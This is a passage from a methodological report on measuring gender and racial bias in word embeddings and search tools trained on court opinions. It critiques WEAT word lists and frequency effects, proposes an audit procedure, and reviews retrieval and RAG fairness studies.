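| Male and female judges' first names | −0.495 | −0.254 | 0.603 |
| Male and female first names from the original test | 0.208 | −0.198 | 0.506 |

Only the last column shows the same direction of association for every list of gender words. Male words are closer to "grant", which Matthews and colleagues call a medium effect. The female terms are slightly closer to pleasant words but further from "grant", so a developer who had checked the vectors only for pleasantness might have concluded that they favoured women.

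Of the three scores in that column, the 0.603 for judges' names is the most reliable. The researchers computed standard errors of between 0.003 and 0.013 by resampling the words, but these look much too small to account for the choice of words when a list has only ten. A rough calculation from d and the list lengths suggests that about one random regrouping in six would equal or exceed the 0.457 for male and female terms. The 0.506 is no more reliable, since it depends on eight names per gender. The judges' list has 76 names per gender, and with that many, a d of 0.603 would come up by chance less than once in a thousand regroupings.

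The most reliable score, 0.603, is also the hardest to interpret. When a judge's name appears near "granted", it refers to the person who ruled on the motion, not the person who won it. The names on the list also belong to parties, witnesses and lawyers, and a static vector combines all of these uses. The score is therefore good evidence that the vectors link men's first names with granting, but weaker evidence that they link men with success.

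### Race results

Matthews and colleagues found that African American and Hispanic surnames had more negative associations than European surnames in both legal tests. For Hispanic surnames, the size of the negative effect depended on the attribute words. It was large in both legal tests but small in the pleasantness test.

Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also much closer to negative legal words. Matthews and colleagues conclude that a positive stereotype does not guarantee fair treatment in a legal setting. That warning is reasonable, but the closeness to negative legal words need not reflect judges' attitudes. Words like "untimely" and "meritless" describe claims, so if people with these surnames appear disproportionately in a kind of case that claimants usually lose, as might be true of some immigration appeals, their surnames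 will end up near such words.

### Dates and areas of law

Some of the opinions are centuries old, so an obvious remedy is to remove the older ones. Matthews and colleagues tried this by retraining the vectors on seven smaller collections, which started in 1865, 1896, 1930, 1954, 1968, 1980 and 2000 and all ended in 2020. Several of the starting years mark legal turning points, such as *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954.

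African American and Hispanic surnames had moderate to large negative associations at every cut-off date. Dropping older opinions slightly weakened their association with negative legal words, but their association with "deny" stayed about the same. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were associated with "deny" only at some cut-offs, most strongly in the vectors trained on opinions from 2000 to 2020. Limiting the training text to recent opinions would therefore have strengthened that association.

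The gender results over time are less consistent. First names gave large scores that swung between positive and negative, perhaps because the gender associated with a name can change over the decades. The male and female terms stayed near neutral on the legal tests, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.457 from the full collection and is another reason not to rely on that figure. The association of men with careers and women with family appeared at every cut-off, on every list.

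These collections overlap because each contains all the opinions from 2000 to 2020. Comparing them is a fair test of whether removing old text helps, but it can't show how biased the opinions of the 1930s were. Jinturkar's comparison of opinions from before and after 1950 is better suited to that.

Next, they used the subject codes that Westlaw's editors assign to divide the opinions into seven areas of law (contracts, crimes, government, persons, property, remedies and torts), and trained separate vectors for each. The career and family association was large in all seven. Male terms leaned towards "grant" in every area except crimes. In their associations with positive and negative legal words, male and female terms differed strongly only in crimes and property.

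The exception for crimes may arise because most criminal defendants are men and courts deny many of their motions and appeals. This would strengthen the association between male words and "deny" and offset a tendency in the other direction. Matthews and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a single score for "legal text" can hide opposite patterns, so someone judging a tool for contract disputes should not rely on a score that comes largely from criminal appeals.

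### Choosing the words from the text itself

*Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) shows that results depend heavily on the word lists. Baker Gillis trained word2vec on 6.7 million US state cases and scored a list of words by its average closeness to male terms minus its average closeness to female terms. These scores are differences between cosines, not values of d, so they will look small beside those of Matthews and colleagues.

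Using eight employment words from Caliskan and colleagues and gendered words from another well-known study, Baker Gillis found that employment leaned towards men by 0.03. That was well within the ordinary variation between words, as scores for the 20,000 most frequent words in the vocabulary had a standard deviation of about 0.07. When Baker Gillis used only some of the words, employment leaned towards women by 0.013. The gendered words included "mother", "uncle" and "nephews", which are also family words and may have pushed both the male and female sets away from employment.

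Baker Gillis then drew word lists from the text itself. Baker Gillis sorted sentences by whether their pronouns and first names were male or female, then compared how often each word occurred in the two sets, with an adjustment to stop rare words from dominating. Apart from pronouns and legal terms, the most male word was "office" and the most female was "husband". Baker Gillis grouped the 250 most male and 250 most female words by theme. Every employment word came from the male list and every family word from the female list. With these words, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 (about two and a half standard deviations) and family towards women by 0.22 (about three).

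An automatic method gave similar results. It grouped the vocabulary into 300 clusters of nearby vectors and kept those that contained at least five of the 500 gendered words. Of the 17 clusters left, 16 leaned toward women or men by more than one standard deviation. Some covered themes that a researcher might not have thought to test. One cluster that leaned toward women contained "unchaste", "seduced" and "illicit", and one that leaned toward men contained "shot", "drunk" and "fight".

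The higher scores are less impressive because the method made them almost inevitable. Baker Gillis picked words that occurred more often in sentences about one gender, then trained vectors on the same text, where words that occur together tend to get similar vectors. The method can reveal which themes differ by gender, but to confirm a difference, a researcher should choose the words from one half of the opinions and test them on vectors trained on the other half.

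The study also repeated the test for each five-year period of the past century. Employment words were more closely associated with men until about 1980, after which the difference stayed near zero. The decline closely followed women's entry into the workforce (an R² of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit), but any two things that change steadily over a hundred years tend to fit each other well. The result seems to conflict with the career association that Matthews and colleagues found in opinions from 2000 onwards. Part of the reason may be that their test subtracts family words from career words, so it can give a high score because women lie close to "children", even if men no longer lie closer to "salary".

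### Other countries and newer models

Most of this work uses US court opinions. Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç (2022), in *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it*, measured gender bias in word vectors trained on legal documents and legislation from several countries, and compared the countries. They also tried to remove the bias. They believed they were the first to study bias in legal text, although Rice and colleagues had published three years earlier. Legislation is a useful addition because it rarely describes individuals, so an association found there is more likely to come from how drafters use words like "he" and "wife" than from who won which case.

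All these studies tested static embeddings, so they are out of date as evidence about current tools. Researchers can adapt WEAT to newer models. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extends the same arithmetic from words to sentences, so a researcher could compare the vector for a short sentence about Ms Garcia with the vector for the same sentence about Ms Schuster. Researchers can also collect sentences that contain a word, compute the word's vector in each, and average the vectors.

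Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, used the averaging approach, with up to 20 sentences per word, and found that in some models nearly all vectors point in almost the same direction, a serious problem called anisotropy. In GPT-2, an older language model, two randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, compared with 0.192 in a set of GloVe vectors. WEAT results then depend on differences in the third decimal place, which d magnifies even if they mean little.

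Their correction, called whitening, uses a reference sample of 100,000 vectors from the model. It subtracts the sample's mean μ from each vector x and then rescales the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Ono and colleagues ran the ten original tests on seven general-purpose models before and after the correction. More than 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse, and some effect sizes increased while others decreased. Ono and colleagues cite the study by Matthews and colleagues as one application of WEAT but did not rerun it, so their work does not show which legal results would hold after the correction.

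A different approach suits models like BERT. Bozdag, Sevim and Koç (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Legal Contextualized Language Models*, measured gender bias in BERT-based models for legal work using test sentences built from templates and crime words in an FBI database. A template test typically hides the pronoun in a sentence about, for example, a person charged with fraud, and compares the probabilities the model gives to "he" and "she". Because the test uses the model's own predictions, it avoids the problem with cosines. However, men commit most recorded violent crime, so a higher probability for "he" in a sentence about robbery may simply reflect that fact. A much larger gap than the crime figures would justify is better evidence of a stereotype.

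Some recent studies of legal models skip association scores. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested LegalBERT on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared its predictions for applicants of different genders and ethnicities, arguing that association scores often don't predict how fair a tool's outputs will be.

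*Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) uses the race keywords from Matthews and colleagues but counts them in Indian and British judgments and in summaries of those judgments by models and experts. On the British judgments, models adapted to law used slightly more words related to Black people than to white people. This difference may not reflect bias, because several British statutes deal with racial discrimination, including three Race Relations Acts, and an accurate summary has to mention the statute at issue.

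None of these studies applies WEAT or a similar test to the passage-embedding models that lead the legal search benchmarks. The evidence of stereotyped associations in those models is still indirect, so someone assessing a tool built on one of them would have to run such a test.

### Running the test on a new tool

The studies suggest a procedure in five steps, which takes a few days if the vectors are available.

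1. **Corpus.** Ideally, test the vectors inside the tool itself, after any fine-tuning. If the supplier won't share them, train or download vectors based on text of the same kind, from the same courts and areas of law. Record what the collection leaves out, as Matthews and colleagues did for tribal courts.

2. **Group words.** Use the words by which the documents actually refer to people. For parties in US opinions that means surnames and pronouns, and for judges it may mean first names. Check the list by hand for ordinary words and place names. Ready-made lists exist, and *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments Using Facebook's Holistic Bias* (2025) applies one to Swiss judgments, but borrowed lists need checking against the text. Dutta, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Societal Inequality from Model Biases*, had to modify existing language tools substantially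 before they could use them to study gender inequality in 17,306 Indian divorce proceedings.

3. **Attribute words.** Derive these from the alleged harm. For the motion tool they would be the words that announce a ruling, and for a tool that summarises custody cases they might be words for caring and earning. Fix the list before computing any scores, and have someone else write a second one. If the two lists give opposite answers, neither is good evidence. Some associations will also record real events. Dutta and colleagues found that the women in their divorce cases had often suffered domestic violence, so words for violence would lie near words for wives even if every judge had written with perfect fairness.

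4. **Controls.** Run the flowers and insects test to check that the vectors capture ordinary meaning. Then split one group's surnames into two random halves and test them against each other, which should give a d near zero. Match the groups for how often their names occur, too. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reports that WEAT scores from Twitter posts appeared to track anti-Black prejudice across US cities, but the rarity of Black names in some places explained every one of the correlations. Rare words tend to land near negative words, whatever they mean. A minimum of 300 opinions per surname, as in the study by Matthews and colleagues, removes the rarest names but does not make the groups equal. For contextual models, compare the scores before and after whitening.

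5. **Uncertainty.** Report the gap in means and the permutation p-value as well as d. Recompute d on random selections of the words to find out whether a few names produce most of the effect. This still treats the vectors as exact, although training starts from random numbers and a rare surname's vector depends on only a few hundred passages. Retraining several times on random samples of the documents gives a better idea of the range. For GloVe vectors, *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) offers a method for estimating the uncertainty.

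## What an association score does and does not show

Someone can run the test carefully and still misread the result. Suppose a test on "grant" and "deny" words gives a d of 0.8 between two groups of surnames. This does not by itself show that judges treat the groups differently, because the gap could also come from the kinds of case each group brings, the words on the lists, how often those words occur, or who actually has the surnames.

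### Case mix

Suppose courts grant 50% of civil motions and 10% of another type, whoever files them. The other type might be petitions from prisoners challenging their convictions, which seldom succeed. Two groups file 100 motions each:

- Group A files 80 civil motions and wins 40, and files 20 of the other type and wins 2. It wins 42% overall.
- Group B files 20 civil motions and wins 10, and files 80 of the other type and wins 8. It wins 18% overall.

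The courts treated similar cases the same way, but Group A's surnames will appear near "granted" far more often than Group B's. Training would encode that difference in the vectors, and WEAT would probably show that Group A's surnames are more closely associated with "grant" than Group B's are.

Case mix can also hide unequal treatment. If courts granted only 45% of Group A's civil motions and 8% of its others, Group A would still win 37.6% of its motions overall, compared with 18% for Group B. The score would then seem to favour Group A, even though the courts were treating that group worse.

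Comparing the groups within a single type of motion would check for this. Matthews and colleagues partly did so by training separate vectors for seven areas of law. An association that appears in all seven, like the one between men and careers, is unlikely to come from the balance between areas. But each area is broad. "Crimes" covers both motions to exclude evidence and prisoners' petitions, so the 80/20 problem can recur within it. The researchers also dropped any word that occurred fewer than 30 times in an area, so the scores for two areas may come from partly different word lists.

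Even if case mix explains the whole score, the association can cause errors in a tool. For example, software might estimate a motion's chances by giving three-quarters of the weight to the success rate for that type of motion and one-quarter to the past success rate for similar surnames. For a civil motion, it would give Group A 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 42 = 48%, and Group B 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 18 = 42%. The right answer for both is 50%. If the software identified the type of motion perfectly, using the surname would not improve the estimate in this example.

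### Word lists

The lists that Matthews and colleagues published in their appendix raise a different problem. The researchers did not report the following analysis of those lists.

The "positive legal" words mostly describe people and the "negative legal" words mostly describe arguments, so a surname can score badly just because judges write about the arguments of people who have it and rarely about their character. For example, a couple in an adoption case whose home the judge calls loving would pull their surname towards the positive list, while a taxpayer with a weak argument would pull theirs towards the negative list, even if the judge liked the taxpayer.

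To check for this, a researcher could write four lists: praise and criticism of people, and praise and criticism of arguments. If the model associates a group more with criticism than with praise in both comparisons, that is much better evidence of a negative association than the original score.

Many of the negative words can also accompany a good outcome for one of the parties. US courts call an agency's decision "arbitrary" and "capricious" when they set it aside, so the surname of an immigrant who wins against the government may be close to both words. "Reversible" is also on the list, although someone appealing a judgment hopes the court will find a reversible error. The list even includes "merit" and "justified", presumably because judges often write that an argument is without merit or that a step was not justified.

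The "grant" and "deny" lists have a similar fault. Forms of "affirm" and "sustain" make up 8 of the 20 "grant" words, and forms of "vacate" and "overrule" make up 8 of the 20 "deny" words. But when an appeal court affirms a decision, the party who appealed has lost. A ruling that affirms a man's conviction therefore adds to his surname's association with "grant", while a ruling that vacates it adds to the association with "deny". A group with many failed criminal appeals could look as if courts favoured it.

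A quick check is to repeat the test with only the forms of "grant" and "deny". A better check is to read a few hundred passages in which a surname appears near a ruling and record who asked for what and who won.

Borrowed word lists also cause problems outside law. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers. One list of "unpleasant" words includes "divorce" and "jail", which in a judgment may simply describe the subject of the case. They also used six different lists of words for women to measure how close those words were to unpleasant words in book reviews. The results were consistent across the lists for reviews of romances but varied widely for reviews of history and biography.

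*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) uses an extreme case to show how an association score can depend on the choice of words. It compares just two words, "door" and "curtain". "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2, the maximum, both times. This always happens with one word in each group, because the effect size is the gap between the two words' scores divided by their standard deviation, which is half the gap (when calculated by dividing by the number of words). The effect size for "dog" and "cat" was also 2, although the gap was only 0.001. Longer lists are harder to manipulate.

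Neutral words provide a baseline for judging an association score. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, compared stereotyped words with neutral words and with unstereotyped words about people. For "priest", the closest words were the unstereotyped ones about people, and the religious stereotypes showed no clear pattern. A legal test could add neutral words such as "filed", "hearing" and "clerk". If Hispanic surnames are closer than European surnames both to these words and to "denied", the result may only show that people with Hispanic surnames appear more often in discussions of procedure.

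### Word frequency and double meanings

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in word2vec and GloVe a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that WEAT can therefore find an association where the text contains none. Suppose a surname's vector has length 3, and its dot product with each of "granted" and "overruled" is 6. Equal dot products mean, roughly, that the surname appears equally often with both words after adjusting for how common each word is. If the vectors for "granted" and "overruled" have lengths 4 and 5, the cosines are 6/(3 × 4) = 0.5 and 6/(3 × 5) = 0.4, so the surname seems more closely associated with "granted".

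They proposed a different measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word *w* and a pair of attribute words *x* and *y*, it is:

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / length of (x − y)

In the example, w · x and w · y are both 6, so RIPA is 0. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, found that three ways of scoring gender bias, including RIPA and one based on cosines, agreed poorly for most words, so switching to RIPA is not a simple fix. Retraining the vectors from 32 different random starting points had much less effect, and scores for most words stayed fairly stable, with more exceptions among rare words.

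In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia at random, which destroyed every real association but left each word as common as before. They trained word vectors on the shuffled text and measured how strongly each word was associated with men or women. Common words still scored as associated with men, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. A likely reason is that "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" only 3.5 million.

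Men probably outnumber women in judicial opinions too, so part of the association between male words and "grant" could arise this way if the "grant" words are more common than the "deny" words. Shuffling the opinions, retraining and repeating the test would show how much. Valentini and colleagues also suggest counting words directly, with a measure that showed no clear dependence on frequency:

log [P(x given A) / P(x given B)]

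P(x given A) is the chance of finding word *x* near a word from group A. If "granted" makes up 3% of the words near male terms and 2% of those near female terms, the measure is log(0.03/0.02) = 0.41. This measure is easy to explain to a lawyer, but it is noisy for rare words and misses pairs of words that share neighbours without appearing together.

Rare names tend to have vectors close to those of negative words, probably because people use negative words less often than positive ones, and vectors tend to group words of similar frequency. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) give this explanation for the misleading WEAT scores from Twitter in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. The scores correlated at 0.23 with a measure of implicit racial bias across 214 US metropolitan areas. Controlling for poverty, education and similar factors barely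 changed the correlation (0.22), but controlling for how often Black names appeared reduced it to 0.06, which was no longer statistically significant.

Rarity probably does not explain all the results for legal opinions. The Hispanic list used by Matthews and colleagues includes very common surnames, such as Gonzalez, Sanchez and Flores, and the Asian and Pacific Islander list includes Nguyen, Patel and Chen. The European list includes uncommon surnames such as Hottenstein and Stunkard. If the names are about as common in opinions as in the population, rarity would tend to push the European surnames towards the negative words. The African American list consists mostly of uncommon names, so it is more important to check whether rarity explains the result of that comparison.

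Contextual models do not remove the problem. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) studied BERT, GPT-2 and two other models, and found that first names used mostly by women or by non-white people were rarer in the training text. A rare name's vector also varied less between sentences than a common name's. In a legal tool, a rare name's vector might therefore change less than a common name's when the sentence describes a loss instead of a win.

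Some surnames have a second meaning that can affect the score. The published lists include "Won" among the Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, "Killings" among the African American ones and "Avers" (a lawyer's word for "asserts") among the European ones. Lawyers also refer to cases by the parties' surnames. The Hispanic list includes "Escobedo", and *Escobedo v. Illinois* is a famous Supreme Court decision on a suspect's right to a lawyer during questioning, so many mentions of the name will be citations in arguments about confessions. Reading 20 random passages for each surname would reveal most of these problems, and recomputing d without each affected surname would show whether any of them matters.

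### Names as stand-ins for people

A surname is only indirect evidence of a person's race, and a first name is only indirect evidence of gender. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) points out that Black and white parents in the US often choose the same names, that "Alex" has no particular gender there, and that many Chinese names lose their gender associations when written in Roman letters. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) notes that the data sets researchers commonly use do not record self-reported race.

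The 90% cut-off that Matthews and colleagues used for surnames makes their lists more distinct but less representative. Many African Americans have surnames such as Williams and Johnson, which they share with millions of white Americans, so those names cannot pass the cut-off. Roughly 40 of the 164 surnames on the African American list are African, such as Okafor, Mensah and Diallo. Many people with these names are probably recent immigrants or their children, so their cases may differ from those of other Black Americans, and the score could partly reflect immigration disputes. Testing the African surnames separately from the rest would show whether one group produces most of the effect.

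Class is harder to separate from race. If people with certain surnames are poorer on average, they may more often go to court without a lawyer and lose for that reason. A researcher could compare only parties who had lawyers, or match surnames by the average income of the people who have them.

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) compared word vectors with 247 people's answers to questions about 57 identities, such as "judge" and "criminal". The vectors matched people's beliefs much more closely for gender than for race, and Joseph and Morgan could be highly confident in the match only for the most salient biases. A race score from legal text is therefore weak evidence of what judges believe, even when the names are well chosen.

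### When the association is true

A developer might reply that an association caused by case mix is a fact, and that the vectors should include it. This is a reasonable defence when a researcher uses the vectors to study the courts. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak accept that a model built to diagnose unfairness should learn such an association in full.

The defence is weaker for a tool that gives advice. Text does not mention things in proportion to how common they are. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak note that people write about heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are not rarer. Training can also exaggerate what the text contains. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "nurse" leaned towards women by 0.190 in Wikipedia's text but by 1.047 in vectors trained on it. For 68 stereotyped words, the average lean rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 neutral words it hardly changed. They attribute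 the increase to shared neighbours, because two words that appear near the same other words can get similar vectors even when they seldom appear together.

More seriously, a tool can repeat a true average where it doesn't apply. Group B's 18% success rate is correct across all its motions but badly wrong for a civil motion. An association can also go out of date. Baker Gillis found that the link between men and employment in US cases weakened as women entered the workforce. A tool that learned from a century of opinions might treat paid work as unusual for a woman claiming lost earnings today, and a lawyer who relied on it would repeat a stereotype that was more accurate in the past.

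So defending an association as factual fails for any tool that applies a group's average to an individual without the context that explains that average. But a critic still has to show that the tool does this, and an association score cannot show it.

### What to report with a score

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) asks researchers who use embeddings as social measures to test for other explanations and state what their measure is sensitive to. Antoniak and Mimno ask them to trace where each word list came from, compare it with alternatives, and publish it with the reasons for choosing it. For a legal tool, a sound report would state:

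- which courts, years and types of case the text covers, with a separate score for each type of case the tool handles
- every word on every list, with its source, and the score from a second list meant to capture the same idea
- how often the words occur, and what score remains after shuffling the text
- how often each surname refers to a party in a sample of passages, and who won in those passages
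- exactly what the names stand for, such as "surnames whose bearers are over 90% Hispanic in the 2010 census", which is a narrower group than "Hispanic litigants"
- the average gap in cosines as well as d, the uncertainty in both, and the same gap for neutral words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that WEAT gives false confidence because it averages each name's cosines before comparing groups, which hides how much the cosines vary. They generated random cosines for two groups of eight names, with no real difference between the groups, and picked out a sample with an effect size (d) of 1.27. They report that about 38% of random samples gave an effect at least as extreme, which is hard to accept because an ordinary t-test on the names' scores implies a figure below 1%. They are more convincing when they argue that d can make a small gap look large. When they analysed the individual cosines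 in that sample, the 95% confidence interval for the gap on one attribute list ran from 0.005 to 0.061.

A careful claim might read: "In vectors trained on these courts' civil opinions, surnames held mostly by Hispanic Americans are on average 0.02 closer to 'denied' than equally common European surnames, and the gap remains within each type of motion." Claiming that the judges were biased, or that a tool will be, requires other evidence.

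## Case search: how associations could change what lawyers find

Lawyers who use a case-search tool tend to read only the first few results. A small change in a case's score can therefore determine whether a lawyer sees it, which makes search the most direct way for an association in the vectors to affect legal work.

### From the query to the first page

Suppose a lawyer searches for "police prolonged traffic stop of Hispanic driver without reasonable suspicion". The software embeds the query and ranks the stored passages by cosine similarity. The word "Hispanic" affects the query's vector, just as the names, pronouns and descriptors in a passage have already affected that passage's vector. Three more steps can then affect what the lawyer sees, though not every tool has the last two:

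1. The software cuts the list. The New Jersey public defenders' tool shows five results by default, as Stammbach and colleagues report.
2. Some tools re-rank the best candidates before showing them, using a slower model called a cross-encoder, which reads the query and the passage together. A descriptor can affect the score again here. Re-ranking can rescue a passage that the vectors placed 40th, but not one that the tool has already dropped.
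3. Some tools pass the top results to a language model, which writes an answer or a summary. The New Jersey tool adds a generated summary of the legal issue and facts to each result, to help lawyers choose which briefs to open. A slanted summary could put a lawyer off a brief that the search had ranked first.

A small drop in score can move a relevant case off the first page of search results. Suppose the first page shows ten results, and the tenth-best of the competing passages scores 0.705. A relevant case that scores 0.712 appears on that page. If the judgment had described the driver as Hispanic instead of white, and that one word lowered its score by 0.010, the case would score 0.702, below ten other passages, and move to the second page, even though its legal reasoning was the same.

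The same loss would not matter to a case that scored 0.730, which would stay on the page, or to one that scored 0.650, which was never on it. For a case with score *s* that loses an amount δ:

places lost = number of other passages that score between s − δ and s

If only two passages score in that range, the case falls two places, but in a collection of millions there could be fifty.

A swap in the query works differently because it changes every passage's score. If replacing "Hispanic" with "white" lowered every score by 0.010, the order would stay the same. The ranking changes only when the swap affects some passages more than others, so a fall in the average score doesn't show that anyone would see different search results.

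### Crime reports that differ by one word

The closest test of this mechanism used police-style records, not case law. Archan Dutta (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, had a language model write 50 incident reports of two to four sentences: 20 on violent crime, 20 on property crime and 10 on neutral matters such as witnesses coming forward. Each report had five versions. Four described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and one gave no race. Dutta ran 20 queries, such as "Who assaulted someone?", against the reports of the matching type, which gave 1,800 scores for each of six embedding models.

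The table shows the results for violent and property crime. The score gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores among the five versions. The change in rank is the average distance in the ranking between a version with a descriptor and the version without one.

| Model | Score gap | Change in rank (places) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
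| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

For both kinds of crime, adding "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" lowered the scores by a statistically significant amount, while adding "White" made no significant difference. The effects were tiny compared with the ordinary variation between scores (*d* was at most 0.068).

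The model with the smallest score gap had the largest change in rank, probably because its scores are so close together that a small drop in score moves a report below many others. A buyer who compared these models only by score gap would choose the one that reorders results most.

Adding "Black" to a report moved it further from the question "Who assaulted someone?", though it should have moved it closer if the models simply linked Black people with crime. Dutta suggests that the models treat white as the default, so that naming any other group makes a report seem less relevant. That would still be a bias, but a different kind from the one Matthews and colleagues found, in which some surnames lay closer to words like "denied". A WEAT score for race and crime words would probably not have predicted the effect of adding "Black".

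The changes in rank are hard to interpret because Dutta ranked all five versions of every report in a single list. Five near-identical texts must take five different places, even if their scores differ only in the tenth decimal place. If the version without a descriptor comes third of the five, the others are 2, 1, 1 and 2 places away, an average of 1.5. If it comes first, the average is 2.5. A model with almost no sensitivity to race would therefore get about the same result as the 1.82 for OpenAI's newer model.

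The ranking method alone can't explain a figure like 7.44. But every competing incident also fills five places in the list, so a fall of seven places may mean only one or two other incidents overtook the report. A real archive would have one version of each report, which would make the numbers smaller, but thousands more reports with similar scores, which would make them larger. The measure also ignores direction, so a rise of seven places counts the same as a fall of seven.

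Dutta's thesis proposal, *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2026), repeats the range of 1.82 to 7.44 places and adds that the average for a single racial group reached 9.58. It argues that such shifts push records out of the top ten. Some probably do, but we can't tell how many from an average, because a record that drops from 60th to 68th was already outside the top ten.

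Dutta also plans to test real police reports and the later steps of a search. One measure divides the bias after re-ranking by the bias in the original ranking, so a ratio above 1 would mean that re-ranking increased the bias. Dutta expects the bias to grow at each step. But it could shrink, because a cross-encoder, which processes the query and the report together, may be better at discounting the person's race when it has no bearing on the question.

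### Sensitivity to a group or to a word

Swapping a name can change a text's search score just because the text now contains a different word. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested this with short professional profiles and queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?". The model, ColBERTv2, keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, finds the best match in the profile for each piece of the query, and adds up the scores of those matches. Swapping one first name for another changed the total score by 11% on average. Substituting an invented string changed it by 14%, while substituting a different number changed it by only 1.5%.

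The model is more sensitive to names than to numbers, but not necessarily because of race or gender. Kong used only five pairs of words for each type of change, too few to say whether names or invented strings have the larger effect. A name's spelling predicted part of its effect about as well as the race and gender people associate with it, and Kong could not separate the two explanations.

Dutta's experiment partly addresses this objection. Adding "white" also lengthened the text but made no significant difference, so the other effects don't come merely from the added length. But "white" is a much more common word than "Hispanic" and has other meanings. Neutral descriptors such as "tall" and "left-handed" would have made a better comparison.

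In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) examined five search models to find where inside them gender affects a document's relevance score. They used 118 web queries for which gender should not matter, and documents in male, female and neutral versions. Their main technique was to run a model on two versions that differ by one word, copy the internal values at one point from the first run into the second, and measure how much the score changes. If this closes the gap between the two versions' scores, the gender information passes through that point.

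The vectors for the individual words contained the information before the model processed the sentence. In most of the models, a few attention heads (components that combine information from different words) then carried it into the final vector. Those heads also helped match words in the document with words in the query.

Switching off these heads reduced the score differences overall, but not for the pairs with the largest gaps between the neutral and gendered versions. In those pairs, the neutral word usually also appeared in the query. For example, a document containing "partner" scored higher for "when is a partner too tall?" than one containing a gendered word. Legal searches must often produce such gaps. If a lawyer searches for "spouse", a judgment that uses "spouse" will tend to rank above one that uses "wife". The lawyer can fix that by searching for both words.

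The overlap also makes the model harder to correct. Chen and colleagues adjusted the heads to favour male or female documents, and the rankings shifted as intended, but they warn that the adjustment may also affect ordinary word matching.

Other evidence suggests that gender has almost no effect on rankings in English. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues made male and female versions of freelancers' profiles and ranked each version separately against the same unchanged competitors, which avoids the problem with Dutta's combined list. In English, where the versions differed by only a few pronouns, the average shift in rank was less than half a place in all 11 models, and the top ten never changed.

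In French, the average shift ranged from 106 to 525 places. Most of the movement was far down the list, but the top ten changed too. Of the French profiles that reached the top ten in either version, 0% to 83% reached it in both, depending on the model. French marks gender in job titles and adjectives as well as pronouns, so the two versions differ in many more words than they do in English. French-language judgments also mark gender, using "la demanderesse" for a female claimant and "le demandeur" for a male one. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence of how a tool would perform for courts in Quebec or Geneva.

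### When the results feed a chatbot

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes its answer from search results, so a change in the results can change the answer. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added each of 21 descriptors of race, gender, sexual orientation or age to each of 100 short texts, making 2,100 queries. They used each query to fetch four comments from a collection of about 140,000 online comments, some of which human readers had labelled toxic. In 599 of the 2,100 tests (28.52%), the number of toxic comments among the four differed from the number for the original text.

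That figure doesn't measure how often the search results changed, because all four comments could change while the number of toxic ones stayed the same. Part of the result also has an innocent explanation. A query that mentions a racial group will tend to fetch comments about that group, and comments about race on a public website are probably more often abusive than comments about other subjects. The search would then be matching topics correctly, but in a collection unsuited to legal advice. Oliveira and colleagues did not report a comparison with neutral descriptors, which would have helped show how much of the change came from adding any word at all.

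They then asked three small language models whether each text was positive, negative or neutral. Adding a descriptor changed the answer in 18% to 33% of tests, which they attribute mainly to the retrieved comments. However, the language models also read the altered text, so the descriptor could have changed the answer even if the search had returned the same comments.

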